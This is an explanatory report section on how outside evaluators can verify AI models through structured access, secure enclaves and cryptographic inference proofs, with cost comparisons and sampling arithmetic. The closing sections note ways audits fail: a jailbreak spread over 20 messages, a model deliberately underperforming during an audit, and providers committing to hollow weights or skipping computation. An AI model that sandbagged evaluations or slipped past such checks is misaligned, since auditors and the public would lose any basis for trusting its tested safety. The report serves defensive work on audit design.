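Evaluators can study a model's internals without holding a copy of it. They send instructions to the company's servers and get back the results, an arrangement researchers call structured access. For example, they might have the server run 1,000 prompts, record the activations, train a probe for deception on half of them, and test the probe on the other half. Tlaie and Farrell use the term "de facto white-box" for the fullest version, in which an evaluator can run any process on the model indirectly but can't copy the weights.

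Companies already have the basic infrastructure for outside access, since customers use APIs to query models and sometimes to fine-tune them. Giving evaluators access to activations and gradients takes more engineering, and the company has to limit what the results reveal. It could, for instance, round the output probabilities or cap the number of requests, but both would make the evaluator's measurements less precise.

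This protects the weights much better than sending them to an evaluator would. But the evaluator sees only the numbers the company's server returns, and has to trust that the company ran the right model and reported the results honestly. Comparing answers from the test interface with answers from the public product is a partial check. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a statistical test for whether an API's answers fit a reference model. A test like this could detect a swap to a very different model, but it would probably miss one that affected only a few answers.

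### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is protected hardware that runs an agreed program and reveals only the result. It is useful when both sides have secrets. Suppose a biosecurity group has 500 unpublished virology questions, and a developer has a model it won't share:

1. Both sides read and approve a short program that asks the questions, marks the answers and outputs a score.
2. The chip loads the program, calculates a fingerprint of it, and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built in. This is called remote attestation.
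3. Each side checks the signature, then sends its secret in encrypted form.
4. The program runs inside the enclave, and both sides receive the score.

The signature is strong evidence that the approved program ran on genuine hardware, but it doesn't show that the developer loaded the same weights it uses to serve customers. Showing that would also require the enclave to publish a fingerprint of the weights, and the public servers to prove they use weights with the same fingerprint.

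Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation depends on the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and on attackers being unable to work out secrets from side effects such as timing. Attestation also works only on certain chips.

*AViD Workshop 2026* describes the basic features as already available in modern CPUs and some AI chips. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents early work with Pattern Labs (now Irregular) on systems that aim to protect weights and users' data by decrypting data only inside servers that can prove they are trustworthy. Turning this work into an audit tool would take more development, and the highest assurance level, AAL-4, would need hardware proofs on a much larger scale. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same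 time.

The main drawback is that an auditor who sees only the score can't tell what produced it. If the model scored 30% because the program kept cutting off its answers, nobody would know. One compromise is for the enclave to also release 20 randomly chosen transcripts, with the sensitive parts removed.

### Cryptographic proofs

Mathematical proofs can replace some of the trust in chip makers. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties it to one set of model weights without revealing them. For each answer, it can then produce a proof that running those weights on the prompt gives that answer. A type of proof called a zkSNARK is short and quick to check, and it reveals nothing else about the weights.

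South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers use such proofs to show that a model with fixed, private weights had achieved a stated score on an evaluation. The obstacle was computing time, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* put at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token as recently as November 2025, for models on the scale of LLaMA 2, an older model from Meta.

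Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced a much faster system, FlashProve, on 2 November. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could reveal when a routing service has secretly substituted a cheaper model or an attacker has tampered with an answer. They might also help check whether companies obey limits on the pace of AI development.

A Chinese news article, 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), compares FlashProve with VerInf, an earlier system that proved answers from the same large model. Song's FlashProve-Next reduces the work by checking a random sample of the calculations. *TensorCommitments*, by Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), presents a much lighter scheme, but they measure its resistance to particular attacks, which gives weaker assurance than a proof that cheating will fail.

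| System | Model tested | Cost to the provider | Cost to the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, with a 93.6 GB proof | 17.7 hours on 20 CPU cores |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 70–95 times the GPU time of ordinary use, with a 19 MB proof | 17 seconds on a 24-thread CPU |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion parameters) | 450 seconds of GPU time, with an 8 MB proof | About 0.01 seconds on a CPU |
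| TensorCommitments | LLaMA 2 | 0.97% extra time | 0.12% of the time the model takes to answer |

The hardware and tasks differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

An overhead of 70 to 95 times is too high to prove every answer, but an auditor needs proofs for only a sample. If the auditor randomly picks one in 10,000 answers after the company has sent them, the proofs add less than 1% to the company's computing bill for answering users. If the company had secretly used another model for 1% of its answers, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of catching it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). This works only if the company can't predict which answers the auditor will pick.

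*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) points out that a verifier accepts a proof if any weights fit the commitment and produce the answer. A provider could advertise a huge model but commit to weights that leave most of it doing trivial work. Auditors can prevent this by inspecting the weights when the provider commits to them, but the proof was supposed to make that kind of access unnecessary.

Many systems also prove a simplified, whole-number version of the calculation, because the rounding in ordinary AI software is awkward to prove. Song notes that the two versions can give different answers, in which case an honest company can't produce a proof. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) adds that proving a later replay doesn't show that the original calculation took place.

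FlashProve-Next works with the software that serves users, but its default settings let a provider skip just under half of the computation in an answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would make proofs take about 6.6 times as many resources.

An evaluator who already has the weights may not need cryptographic proofs. Running the model again takes much less computation, although rounding differences complicate the comparison. *DiFR* (2025) cites a case in which one model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs, even with random choice switched off. Its method allows for these differences and can detect almost perfectly, within 300 tokens, whether a provider has compressed the model to save money. The evaluator needs the weights, the full prompt and the random seed, so the method suits a team inside the company. Cryptographic proofs are more useful to the public,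 or to a foreign government that the company would never let in.

### The right model and the wrong test

Suppose an auditor asks a model 300 single questions about making a nerve agent and gets no usable instructions. The developer commits to the tested weights and provides a valid proof with each later answer. Users can then be almost certain that they are talking to the audited model.

A month later, someone gets the instructions by spreading the request over 20 messages. The auditor had never tried a long conversation. The proof for the dangerous answer is valid too, because the audited model did produce it.

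A proof also wouldn't expose a model that had deliberately underperformed during the audit, since its weights would be the same afterwards. And if the proof covers only the weights, the developer could loosen a filter or connect the model to new tools and every proof would still pass.

In the earlier example of a claim about low cyber risk, someone was 95% sure of each of five premises, and so about 77% sure of all five. A perfect cryptographic proof that the tested model is the one in use would raise their overall confidence to about 81% (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). But 95% is generous for the premise that the tests measured the model's full capability. If they are only 70% sure of that premise, their overall confidence falls to about 57%, and the perfect proof raises it only to 60%. Better tests that made them 95% sure of that premise would alone raise their overall confidence to 77%.
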